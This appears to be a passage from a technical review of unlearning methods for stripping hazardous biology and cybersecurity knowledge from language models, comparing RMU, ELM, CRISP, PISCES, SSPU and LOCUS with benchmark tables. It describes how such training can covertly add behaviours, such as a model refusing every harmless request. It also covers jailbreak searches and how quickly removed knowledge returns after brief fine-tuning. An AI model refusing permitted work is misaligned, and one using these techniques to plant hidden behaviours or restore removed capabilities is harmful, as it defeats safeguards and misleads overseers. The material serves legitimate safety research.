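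In a toy example, the model's activations at the chosen layer have two numbers, with $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, -0.8)$, $c = 20$ and $\alpha = 300$. The target for hazardous text is $(12, -16)$. Partway through training, the model processes a piece of hazardous text and gives $(9, -10)$, so the forget loss is $3^2 + 6^2 = 45$. On a piece of harmless text, the original model gives $(2, 5)$ and the model under training gives $(2.1, 4.8)$, so the retain loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. The total loss is $45 + 300 \times 0.05 = 60$. Because $\alpha$ is large, even this small drift on harmless text adds 15 to the total. The training program then calculates how each trainable weight affects the total and moves each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. The next step uses new texts and the same $\mathbf{u}$.

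Li and colleagues found they could update just three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, which saved enough memory to fine-tune a model with 34 billion parameters. The direction $\mathbf{u}$ has to stay fixed throughout training. Dang and colleagues tested this on a close relative of RMU that adds $c\,\mathbf{u}$ to the original activation instead of replacing that activation. WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 26.5% with one fixed direction, but only to 53.1% with a new random direction at every step, because the steps largely cancelled one another.

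The first version of the method, called CUT, used a meaningful direction. For a keyword such as "penetration testing", Li and colleagues subtracted the model's activation on a prompt that cast it as an expert from its activation on a prompt that cast it as a novice. They argued that this would be more precise than a generic direction, but the version now in general use has a random one. Dang and colleagues report that Li and colleagues later explained that the method may work by making the activations on hazardous text much larger, whatever their direction, which would give the later layers a strong signal unrelated to the question.

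Li and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but the method worked better with text unlike the forget set, because such text did not reteach the model what it had just unlearned. This choice helps explain why the method damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology, which nothing in the loss protected.

The original results, from CUT, were a clear advance on SCRUB and SSD, two earlier unlearning methods:

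| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unmodified | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, unmodified | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% | 7.11 |

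Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answer from the altered model's activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for jailbreak prompts extracted the answers from the unmodified Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the altered model still produced gibberish after 2,500. The jailbreak test used only one question from each subject.

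### ELM

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), introduced in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), trains the model to continue hazardous text as it would if told that the writer knew nothing about the subject. This training specifies what the model should write in place of the hazardous content, which scrambling its activations does not.

They run the original model on each hazardous text three times: once as it stands, once after a prefix that attributes the text to an expert ($c_-$) and once after a prefix that attributes it to a novice ($c_+$). The target probabilities are

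$$P^{\text{erased}}(X) \propto P(X)\left(\frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that the next word could be a technical term, with probability 0.6, or a vague one, with probability 0.4. With the expert prefix the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and with the novice prefix they are 0.2 and 0.8. At $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$ and the vague one $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$. Rescaled to add up to one, these become about 0.09 and 0.91.

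The erase loss trains the model to match the target probabilities on the forget set, and the retain loss trains it to match its original probabilities on other text. For smaller models, a third loss trains on passages generated from the target probabilities, to keep the writing fluent. Gandikota and colleagues trained only low-rank corrections to the early layers, which they found more precise than general fine-tuning. They used 5,000 biology texts and 1,000 cybersecurity texts, each at most 700 characters long.

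| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, unmodified | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, unmodified | 71.3% | 46.7% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU | 46.2% | 31.9% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM | 32.2% | 27.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, unmodified | 82.7% | 61.8% | 80.8% |
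| Qwen2.5-32B, ELM | 33.1% | 27.1% | 78.4% |

The two methods are about equal on Zephyr, but ELM is much better on the Llama model. ELM also lowered the biology score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 82.4% to 33.7%, so it works on models far larger than those in the clamping experiments.

The evidence that ELM writes more fluently is weaker. Gandikota and colleagues used a second model to measure how predictable the generated text was, with lower scores meaning more predictable. On Zephyr, ELM scored 10.9 and RMU 24.8. But on Llama 3 8B Instruct, RMU scored 3.0, lower than ELM's 7.4 and the unmodified model's 3.6. A low score does not guarantee sensible writing, because repetitive nonsense is also easy to predict.

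ELM's loss applies only to output probabilities, so a model could satisfy it perfectly by writing like a novice while keeping all its knowledge. Gandikota and colleagues therefore also looked for traces of the knowledge in the internal layers.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

RMU is still one of the most widely used methods, according to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), and it did best overall in the nine-way comparison by Gu and colleagues. It was also quick in their tests, taking about four minutes on two graphics processors, compared with 25 minutes for a variant of NPO and three and a half hours for training the model to reply "I don't know".

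The results of fine-tuning vary a great deal between models. On the base version of Llama 3 8B, Gandikota and colleagues found that RMU left biology accuracy at 49.4% and cut MMLU accuracy from 62.1% to 40.1%. A close relative of RMU, from Dang and colleagues, did much better on the Instruct version, lowering average WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 34.0% and MMLU accuracy by only about one point. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same method lowered WMDP accuracy only from 64.4% to 58.8%. Poor settings probably explain some of the failures. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) lists the target layer, the trainable layers, the subset of weights and the value of $c$ as separate settings to tune. A developer who fine-tunes doesn't have to find the right features, but still has to tune these settings.

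Several newer methods keep the basic idea but change where the activations go. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that a random push is indiscriminate, and concentrates the push on the parts of the activation that matter most for the forget set. *Forget What Comes Next* argues that RMU erases harmless distinctions because it moves the activations for all hazardous text to a single point. Its alternative requires only that the final activations carry no information about the next token, so texts about an actor and a literature professor, for example, can still produce different activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that RMU mostly moves activations along their main directions of variation, where further training easily reverses the change. It therefore confines the push to the minor directions.

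### Is the change shallow?

The main objection to fine-tuning is still that it is opaque and may only hide the knowledge rather than remove it. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) concluded that RMU works largely by adding a lot of noise to the residual stream on hazardous prompts, and that much, but not all, of the lost knowledge returns when the noise is removed.

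The altered models' answers also look more like the result of disrupted processing than of missing knowledge. The RMU-trained Gemma that Farrell and colleagues tested heavily favoured the letter "A". Losing knowledge of a subject would not explain so strong a preference, but being unable to process the question might well. Gu and colleagues found that RMU models often invent things in free-form answers. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, the RMU model made up a description. On the biology questions it declined to answer or expressed uncertainty only 1.36% of the time, slightly less often than the unmodified model (1.85%). False answers may hinder someone trying to build a weapon, but they could also seriously mislead a pharmacist.

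*Leak@k* (2025) and Gu and colleagues report apparently conflicting results from offering RMU models "I don't know" as an answer. In *Leak@k*, an RMU model chose a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", 62.5% of the time, compared with 12.4% for the original model. In Gu and colleagues' test, the RMU model chose "I don't know" only 8.79% of the time. *Leak@k* scored the options by the probability the model assigned to their wording, whereas Gu and colleagues had the model pick a letter. A model with scrambled activations may assign a higher probability to a common apology than to a technical phrase, so the 62.5% is weak evidence that the model detects when it lacks the answer.

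### Side behaviours

Dang and colleagues found that RMU-style training can also change behaviour unrelated to the forget set. They replaced the random direction with one that represents a particular concept, and trained on the same hazardous texts. The model lost WMDP accuracy as usual but also acquired a behaviour related to the concept.

The truthfulness direction raised Zephyr's accuracy on one multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 44.9%, while a random direction barely changed it. With a direction for positive sentiment, Zephyr labelled 44.9% of negative sentences as positive, up from 13.3%. A direction for naming capital cities raised its accuracy on that task from 24.6% to 69.0% when the prompt gave no instructions. With a refusal direction, Llama 3 8B refused 100% of a set of harmless requests, up from 3.8%. A related method that removes the refusal direction cut the same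 model's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%.

The usual tests would not reveal such a change. The Llama model that refused every harmless request scored 31.8% on WMDP and 62.5% on MMLU. The model trained with a random direction, which refused only 4.8% of those requests, scored 34.0% and 62.7%. Nobody could tell from these scores alone which model was unusable, or whether a developer had secretly added an unwanted behaviour through a supposed safety measure.

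Random directions are not always harmless either. In one of Dang and colleagues' runs with a random direction, Mistral-7B gave neither of the two permitted answers on 93.2% of positive sentences, although the original model had always given one of them. In another run, it did this on only 0.5% of negative sentences. Dang and colleagues describe the effect of random directions as marginal in several of their experiments, but the first run suggests that an unlucky direction or setting can ruin a simple skill.

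### The defenders' replies

Li and colleagues designed their method for models hosted by a company, whose users cannot remove the noise from the residual stream. An RMU co-author made a similar point in a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's post, but also wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal. This argument holds for hosted models, but limiting the method to them loses much of the advantage of a change that stays with the weights when they are copied.

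Another reply is that the tests can mislead. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, argue that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model. If a tester retrains a model on biology and it then answers biology questions, the tester may have taught it the answers. This is a good objection to careless retraining tests, but a much weaker one against Arditi and Chughtai, because removing noise doesn't teach the model any biology.

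A developer can also choose a useful side behaviour, such as declining to answer. Gu and colleagues replaced RMU's random direction with one taken from the model's activations when it declines to answer, and trained an RMU model further with this new target. The model then declined 60.86% of the biology questions, and declined both the question and a follow-up in 45.42% of cases. When they instead fine-tuned the RMU model on "I don't know" replies, it declined slightly more questions at first (63.41%) but declined both the question and the follow-up in only 26.17% of cases. The new direction therefore made the model's answers more honest, but these results do not show that the knowledge had gone.

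Dang and colleagues accept that their own methods may only mask knowledge. Xu and colleagues point out more generally that changing a model's parameters does not by itself show that anything has been removed. Fine-tuning is more likely than clamping to have altered what the model stores, but a developer has to test whether it did before relying on it.

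## The case for using features to guide changes to the weights

A clamp leaves the weights unchanged, so people who copy the weights can run the model without it. A fine-tuning method like RMU does change the weights, but it moves the whole activation on hazardous text, including the parts that represent ordinary biology. A developer can try to avoid both problems by using features to decide what to remove, then changing the weights to remove it.

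### Choosing features without a person

*CRISP*, which appeared at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, describes a direct way to combine the two approaches. The method first runs the model and its SAEs over a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set consists of abstracts on expert-level virology and the retain set of abstracts on general biology. The features that stand out on the forget set should therefore be specific to virology, whereas a comparison with Wikipedia would also pick out features for biology in general.

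The method then computes two numbers for each feature $i$:

$$\Delta\phi_i = \phi_i(\text{forget}) - \phi_i(\text{retain}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{A_i(\text{forget})}{A_i(\text{retain}) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the number of tokens on which feature $i$ is active, $A_i$ is its total strength over all tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method takes the $k$ features with the largest count difference $\Delta\phi_i$ and drops any whose activation ratio $\rho_i$ is below 3.

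Suppose a virus feature is active on 9,000 forget tokens and 1,000 retain tokens, with total strengths of 27,000 and 2,000. Its count difference is 8,000 and its strength ratio is 13.5, so the method keeps it. A punctuation feature is active on 60,000 forget tokens and 50,000 retain tokens, with total strengths of 120,000 and 100,000. It has a larger count difference of 10,000, but its ratio is only 1.2, so the method drops it. A feature for one rare virus might be active on 40 forget tokens and no retain tokens. Its ratio would be very large, but its count difference of 40 is probably too small to reach the top $k$.

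The method repeats this in several layers. The best settings for Gemma 2 2B used six layers between the 4th and the 14th, with $k$ set to 30 for biology and 50 for cybersecurity. Nobody checks the list by hand, and a few features chosen for Gemma have labels that seem unrelated to biology.

### Training the features away

The second stage fine-tunes the model with LoRA so that the chosen features, $S$, stay inactive on hazardous text. *CRISP* combines three losses:

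$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\text{forget}}\,\mathbb{E}_{i\in S}\big[a_i^{(t)} + \lambda c_t\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim\text{retain}}\big\|h^{(t)} - h_0^{(t)}\big\|_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + 0.99\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}$$

In the unlearning loss, $a_i^{(t)}$ is the strength of feature $i$ on token $t$, and $c_t$ is the average strength of all the SAE's features on that token. The retention loss, like RMU's, keeps the activation $h^{(t)}$ close to its value in the original model, $h_0^{(t)}$. The coherence loss measures how far the final-layer activations are from the original model's on 20 short, harmless explanations per subject, such as how vaccines work. It is meant to keep the model's writing fluent on topics close to the dangerous ones.

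The term $\lambda c_t$ makes the training less selective because it covers every feature in the dictionary. Training therefore also suppresses harmless features that are active on hazardous text, though less strongly than the chosen ones. In the best biology settings for Gemma, $\lambda$ was 30. With 30 chosen features in a dictionary of about 16,000, an extra unit of strength in a chosen feature then adds about 19 times as much to the loss as one in any other feature.

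This training is meant to reduce the strength of the chosen features to zero, whereas a negative clamp sets it below zero. Without a clamp, a feature's strength cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops acting on a chosen feature once it is inactive. Farrell and colleagues got no effect from zeroing one biology feature, but CRISP suppresses dozens of features in at least six layers, which leaves fewer other features to compensate.

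A low unlearning loss is weak evidence that a model has lost its knowledge of virology. The loss falls when the SAE's encoder gives lower activations for the virology features. This can happen because the model no longer represents virology, or because it represents virology in directions that the encoder doesn't detect. The SAE learned its features from the original model, so it could easily miss such a shift.

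### The comparison with RMU and ELM

The researchers compared CRISP with RMU and ELM on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They ran an automated search over 200 settings for each method, using half of the WMDP questions to choose among the settings and the other half for the final test. They measured side effects on knowledge close to the target with MMLU's high school and college questions on biology or computer science. This test was harder than the one in the main clamping experiments, which had mostly avoided harmless biology. A language model also graded 100 short continuations per subject for fluency, on a scale from 0 to 2.

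| Subject, model and method | WMDP | Harmless questions in the same field | All of MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama, unmodified | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Biology, Llama, ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| Biology, Llama, RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Biology, Llama, CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Biology, Gemma, unmodified | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
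| Biology, Gemma, ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| Biology, Gemma, RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| Biology, Gemma, CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, unmodified | 41.0% | 54.0% | 61.2% | 1.27 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, ELM | 30.8% | 53.0% | 58.6% | 0.99 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, RMU | 33.7% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 0.68 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama, CRISP | 29.4% | 53.0% | 58.9% | 1.14 |
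| Cybersecurity, Gemma, unmodified | 33.9% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 1.05 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma, ELM | 28.9% | 29.0% | 38.7% | 0.76 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma, RMU | 28.7% | 36.0% | 44.8% | 0.64 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma, CRISP | 27.3% | 38.0% | 46.3% | 0.81 |

The biology results are the best evidence for combining features with fine-tuning. On Llama, CRISP reduced WMDP accuracy the most and lowered performance on harmless biology by only 2.7 points, compared with 9.1 for RMU and 14.6 for ELM. On Gemma, RMU and ELM brought WMDP accuracy slightly closer to chance than CRISP did, but they damaged performance on harmless biology much more.

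Cybersecurity is a weaker test because there was less to remove. The unmodified Gemma scored only nine points above chance. On Llama, RMU did better than CRISP on both measures of harmless knowledge, although it removed less of the dangerous knowledge. The scores for harmless computer science are all whole numbers, which suggests the test had about 100 questions, so RMU's two-point lead there may come from only two answers.

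The researchers also combined all their measures into an overall score using a harmonic mean, which a single bad result pulls down sharply. On Llama biology, CRISP scored 60.1, RMU 52.5 and ELM 33.9. Leaving out fluency reduces CRISP's lead over RMU from 7.6 points to 2.7. On Gemma cybersecurity, CRISP scored 49.0 and the unmodified model 52.6, so by this measure the removal did more harm than good. In a test of removing knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama, CRISP scored 53.8 and RMU 58.0, although CRISP lowered accuracy on the Harry Potter questions further.

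Samples of the models' writing illustrate the low fluency scores. When the researchers gave the altered Gemma models a harmless opening about carcinogens, CRISP's version explained mutations, RMU's repeated itself and ELM's produced a string of web formatting codes. But the comparison may be unfair to ELM. The search for settings considered accuracy but not fluency, and Gandikota and colleagues had used ELM to bring a similar Llama model much closer to chance on WMDP biology.

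The most important gap is that the researchers did not test CRISP against people trying to extract the knowledge. They acknowledge that some of it may persist in the model, and anyone with the weights could try to restore it by retraining.

### A relearning test on everyday subjects

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) ran part of the missing test, though not on weapons. They removed 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis, from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. CRISP lowered Llama's multiple-choice accuracy on these concepts to 36.9%. They then fine-tuned the altered models on a small set of paragraphs about each concept. After this fine-tuning, Llama's accuracy was between 70% and 76% for the earlier removal methods, including CRISP and RMU.

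Suslik and colleagues suspected that those methods had overlooked the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the model's first layer. The embedding of a word like "Hogwarts" may already contain information about Harry Potter, which would make the subject easier to relearn. Their method, EMBER, splits the embeddings into directions that small groups of tokens share. It then subtracts the directions related to the concept from the embeddings of the relevant tokens, which make up at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

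Adding EMBER to CRISP and RMU reduced accuracy after relearning by 31% to 33% on Llama and by 16% to 24% on Gemma. When the team combined it with their own way of editing the later layers, Llama's accuracy recovered to only 35%. The choice of directions mattered, since EMBER on its own left Llama with 45.8% accuracy on the concepts, while adding random noise to the same embeddings left it with 76.9%.

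This may be harder for dangerous biology. The damage to fluency fell mainly on words specific to the removed concept, such as "Hogwarts", which few people need in other contexts. But much of the vocabulary of virology is also used in medicine.

### Editing concept directions inside the weights

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, use features to change the weights without any fine-tuning. Their method, PISCES, works on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately and seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

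$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The amounts $a_j$ depend on the text, but the vectors $\mathbf{v}_j$ are rows of a weight matrix. Because the output is a sum of these vectors, an SAE trained on MLP outputs can also break down the vectors themselves. If $m_{jf}$ is the amount of feature $f$ in vector $\mathbf{v}_j$, and $\hat m_f$ is the largest amount in any of the vectors, the basic edit is

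$$m_{jf} \leftarrow -\mu\,\hat m_f \quad \text{wherever} \quad m_{jf} \ge \tau\,\hat m_f$$

Suppose the largest amount of a feature in any vector is 2, with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 10$. A vector with 1.4 of the feature exceeds the threshold of 1, so PISCES sets that amount to $-20$, rebuilds the vector with the SAE's decoder and puts it back into the model. A vector with 0.6 stays unchanged. Leaving most vectors unchanged matters because each rebuilt vector contains a small error, and these errors add up.

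The result is a negative clamp written into the weights. However, if the model uses a vector with a negative $a_j$, the same edit would strengthen the concept. PISCES therefore checks how the model uses each vector on the forget set and reverses the edit where necessary.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the features by looking at which words each one makes more or less likely. For the concept "Culture of Greece", they kept a feature that promoted many forms of the word "Greek" and rejected one that mixed Greece with Italians, Egyptians and Tajikistan. A person makes this choice, usually in under a minute.

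They removed 11 concepts from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, trying 100 settings for each method. They then asked the models open questions, which require writing an answer rather than picking one. The table gives each result as a percentage of the unmodified model's score.

| Model and method | Removed concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Removed concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
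| Gemma, ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% | 79.4% |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% | 51.5% |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 98.2% | 103.1% |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 99.3% | 93.2% |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 99.4% | 65.4% |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU were nearly equal until the researchers retrained the models. The RMU model then regained almost everything it had lost, while the PISCES model returned to about two-thirds of its original score. The retraining texts were about the concept, but the researchers had filtered out sentences that seemed to contain answers to the test questions. Most of the recovered knowledge had therefore probably remained in the weights, which largely answers Feng and colleagues' objection that retraining may teach the model the answers.

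PISCES depends heavily on the quality of the SAE. It worked best for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland, which had clear SAE features, and less well for uranium, which did not. Across the 11 concepts, the better the chosen features matched the concept, the less accuracy remained (a correlation of $-0.72$). The poor result for uranium is worrying because it is one of the concepts most relevant to weapons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested broad everyday concepts rather than WMDP, and it is uncertain whether an SAE would have clear features for the much narrower knowledge that makes virology dangerous.

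### Features as limits on fine-tuning

A developer can also keep RMU's training and use features to restrict it. In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rank SAE features by how strongly they respond to the forget set. They use the directions of a top-ranked group of features to define a relevant subspace, with basis $U_{\text{rel}}$, and those of a bottom-ranked group to define an irrelevant one, with basis $U_{\text{irr}}$. Each subspace is the set of all activations that can be made by adding up its group's directions in any amounts.

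The method, SSPU, changes RMU in two ways. RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction, which could partly overlap with the hazardous subject. SSPU takes a random vector $\mathbf{r}$, keeps only the part that lies in the irrelevant subspace, and scales it to length $\gamma$:

$$\mathbf{c} = \gamma\,\frac{U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}}{\big\|U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}\mathbf{r}\big\|_2}$$

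SSPU also adds a loss that penalises any change to a weight $p$, relative to its starting value $p_0$, that lies outside the relevant subspace:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_p \big\|(I - U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^{\top})(p - p_0)\big\|_2^2$$

These weights read from the residual stream, so a change inside the relevant subspace should alter how the layer responds to the hazardous subject and have little effect on anything else. The penalty on changes outside the subspace has a coefficient of only 0.0001, so it discourages them but does not rule them out.

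Wang and colleagues tested SSPU on removing cybersecurity knowledge from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Besides MMLU, they used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| Pushing one SAE feature down at run time | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
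| NPO | 28.2% | 52.4% | 41.6% | 0.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

SSPU's advantage over RMU is modest. RMU was already within about two points of chance, so there was little left to remove, and RMU kept slightly more MMLU accuracy. SSPU preserved more mathematical ability. When the researchers reworded the questions in four ways that people use to get past safeguards, SSPU's accuracy stayed at or below 25% each time and averaged 2.8 points lower than RMU's. The accuracy of the model with one suppressed feature recovered to between 33% and 42%.

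The very poor results for run-time suppression are weak evidence about clamping in general, because Wang and colleagues suppressed only one feature and, unlike Muhamed and colleagues, did not use a gate to exempt harmless passages.

### Locating a capability by swapping activations

CRISP, PISCES and SSPU all need an SAE already trained for the model. Das and Roy (2026) instead find the directions by comparing pairs of prompts in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. Their method, LOCUS, starts with hazardous questions from WMDP. For each one, a language model writes a harmless version that keeps the topic, structure and approximate length but replaces the dangerous aim. Any difference between the target model's activations on the two prompts should reflect the hazard rather than the general subject.

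To find out which parts of the model matter, LOCUS runs it on both prompts and swaps the activations of one component at a time. It measures the effect on $s$, the score the model gives the correct answer minus the average score of the wrong ones. With $x_h$ for the hazardous prompt, $x_b$ for the harmless one, and $h_l^h$ and $h_l^b$ for component $l$'s activations on each, the component's causal score is

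$$C_l = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_h) - s(x_h;\, h_l^h \leftarrow h_l^b)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_b;\, h_l^b \leftarrow h_l^h) - s(x_b)\big]$$

The left-hand term tests whether the component is necessary by measuring how much the score on the hazardous prompt falls when the component receives the harmless activation. The right-hand term tests whether it is sufficient by measuring how much the score on the harmless prompt rises when the component receives the hazardous activation. For example, if the hazardous prompt's score falls from 3.0 to 1.2 and the harmless prompt's score rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the component's causal score is $1.8 + 0.7 = 2.5$.

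LOCUS applies this test to whole layers, then to the blocks inside the most important layers, then to individual weight matrices, keeping the top 20% each time. In the final training stage, it usually allows only 1% of the weights in the selected matrices to change.

Das and Roy report that in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters, the top 20% of modules carry about 58% of the causal effect, compared with 20% if the effect were spread evenly. That figure pools biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When modules are ranked separately for each subject, the top 20% carry only 45% to 49%. If pooling only added up positive scores, the pooled share could not be higher than all three separate shares, so the lower figures are a safer guide. Either way, much of the capability lies outside the top 20% of modules.

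The ranking still contains useful information. When Das and Roy intervened on a small number of modules, choosing them with LOCUS generally reduced WMDP accuracy much more than choosing the same number at random. The advantage shrank as they included more modules.

### Removing what does not overlap with useful skills

For each selected weight matrix, LOCUS takes the differences between the activations on hazardous and harmless prompts and finds the few directions along which they vary most. These form the capability subspace, with basis $V_h$. Eight directions captured about 76% of the variation, and going beyond 16 made little difference to WMDP accuracy. LOCUS also builds a utility subspace, with basis $V_u$, from activations on ordinary harmless text. It then removes from the capability directions whatever they share with the utility directions, and stops the weight matrix $W$ from reading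 what remains:

$$Q = \mathrm{orth}\big[(I - V_uV_u^{\top})V_h\big], \qquad W' = W\,(I - \lambda QQ^{\top})$$

Here $\mathrm{orth}$ converts the remaining directions into mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit from 0 to 1.

A two-dimensional example shows how some of the capability remains. Let the utility direction be $(1, 0)$ and the capability direction be $(0.5, 0.87)$. Removing the shared part from the capability direction gives $(0, 0.87)$, or $(0, 1)$ after rescaling. At full strength, the edited matrix treats the activation $(3, 2)$ as $(3, 0)$. This preserves the useful direction, along with the part of the capability that points along it. The overlap here is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, on a scale from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical). Das and Roy measured overlaps between 0.19 and 0.32 in the three models they studied, so a method that protects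 everything useful must leave some of the dangerous capability in place.

Finally, LOCUS runs 100 steps of training to suppress other routes to the same answers. Before each step, it removes any part of the update that would noticeably affect performance on harmless text, according to an estimate that holds for small changes.

On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of the model's performance on five general tests. Gradient ascent on the whole model lowered accuracy to 39.8% and, according to Das and Roy, kept 87.4% of general performance. The 87.4% seems to be wrong. Averaging the separate test results the way they describe reproduces the 95.8% for LOCUS but gives only about 79% for gradient ascent, so LOCUS's advantage may be larger than they report. Gradient ascent is also easy to beat. Das and Roy tested gradient difference and an activation-based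 method too, which kept 91.2% and 94.0%, but they did not compare LOCUS with CRISP.

An accuracy of 38.9% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. The model kept more than a third of its above-chance accuracy, and CRISP got much closer to chance on Llama. The remaining accuracy is partly deliberate, because Das and Roy chose the gentlest settings that achieved at least 90% of the maximum forgetting. But stronger settings would not have helped much. When they let LOCUS change 5% of the weights instead of 1%, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.8%, and the model kept 91.8% of its general performance instead of 96.1%.

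The average also combines three separate models, each with only one subject removed. With biology removed, for example, Qwen3-8B scored 37.8% on biology, while its scores on cybersecurity (61.2%) and chemistry (59.3%) barely changed. This is good evidence that the edits were specific, but it doesn't show what would happen to general performance if a developer removed all three subjects from one model.

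### Slower recovery

Das and Roy then tried to restore the biology knowledge. They fine-tuned each altered model with LoRA on 100 hazardous biology examples and measured WMDP biology accuracy during training. The unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 64.8%.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 58.2% | 64.1% |
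| Activation-based method | 42.3% | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |

LOCUS slowed recovery considerably but did not prevent it. After 25 steps, the LOCUS model had regained about a quarter of its lost accuracy, while the model altered by gradient ascent had regained most of what it had lost. After 100 steps, the LOCUS model had regained about three-quarters, and its accuracy was still rising. A hundred steps on a hundred examples is a very small amount of training, which anyone who can run the model could easily do.

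The recovery is striking because the knowledge had seemed gone from the layers LOCUS edited. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from those layers scored about 31.5%, compared with about 67% to 68% for the other methods. Das and Roy accept that LOCUS has not permanently deleted the capability. Its return after so little training suggests that much of what the model needed was still in the weights, in a form the classifiers could not read.

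## Whether the right features can be found reliably

In April 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers investigated why Claude Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, had refused a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. They described the case in *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal results that they asked readers to treat like early findings shared at a lab meeting. They built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a chosen output word, in this case the first word of the refusal. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to predict the output of the model's MLPs. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the features don't account for, and they have no interpretation.

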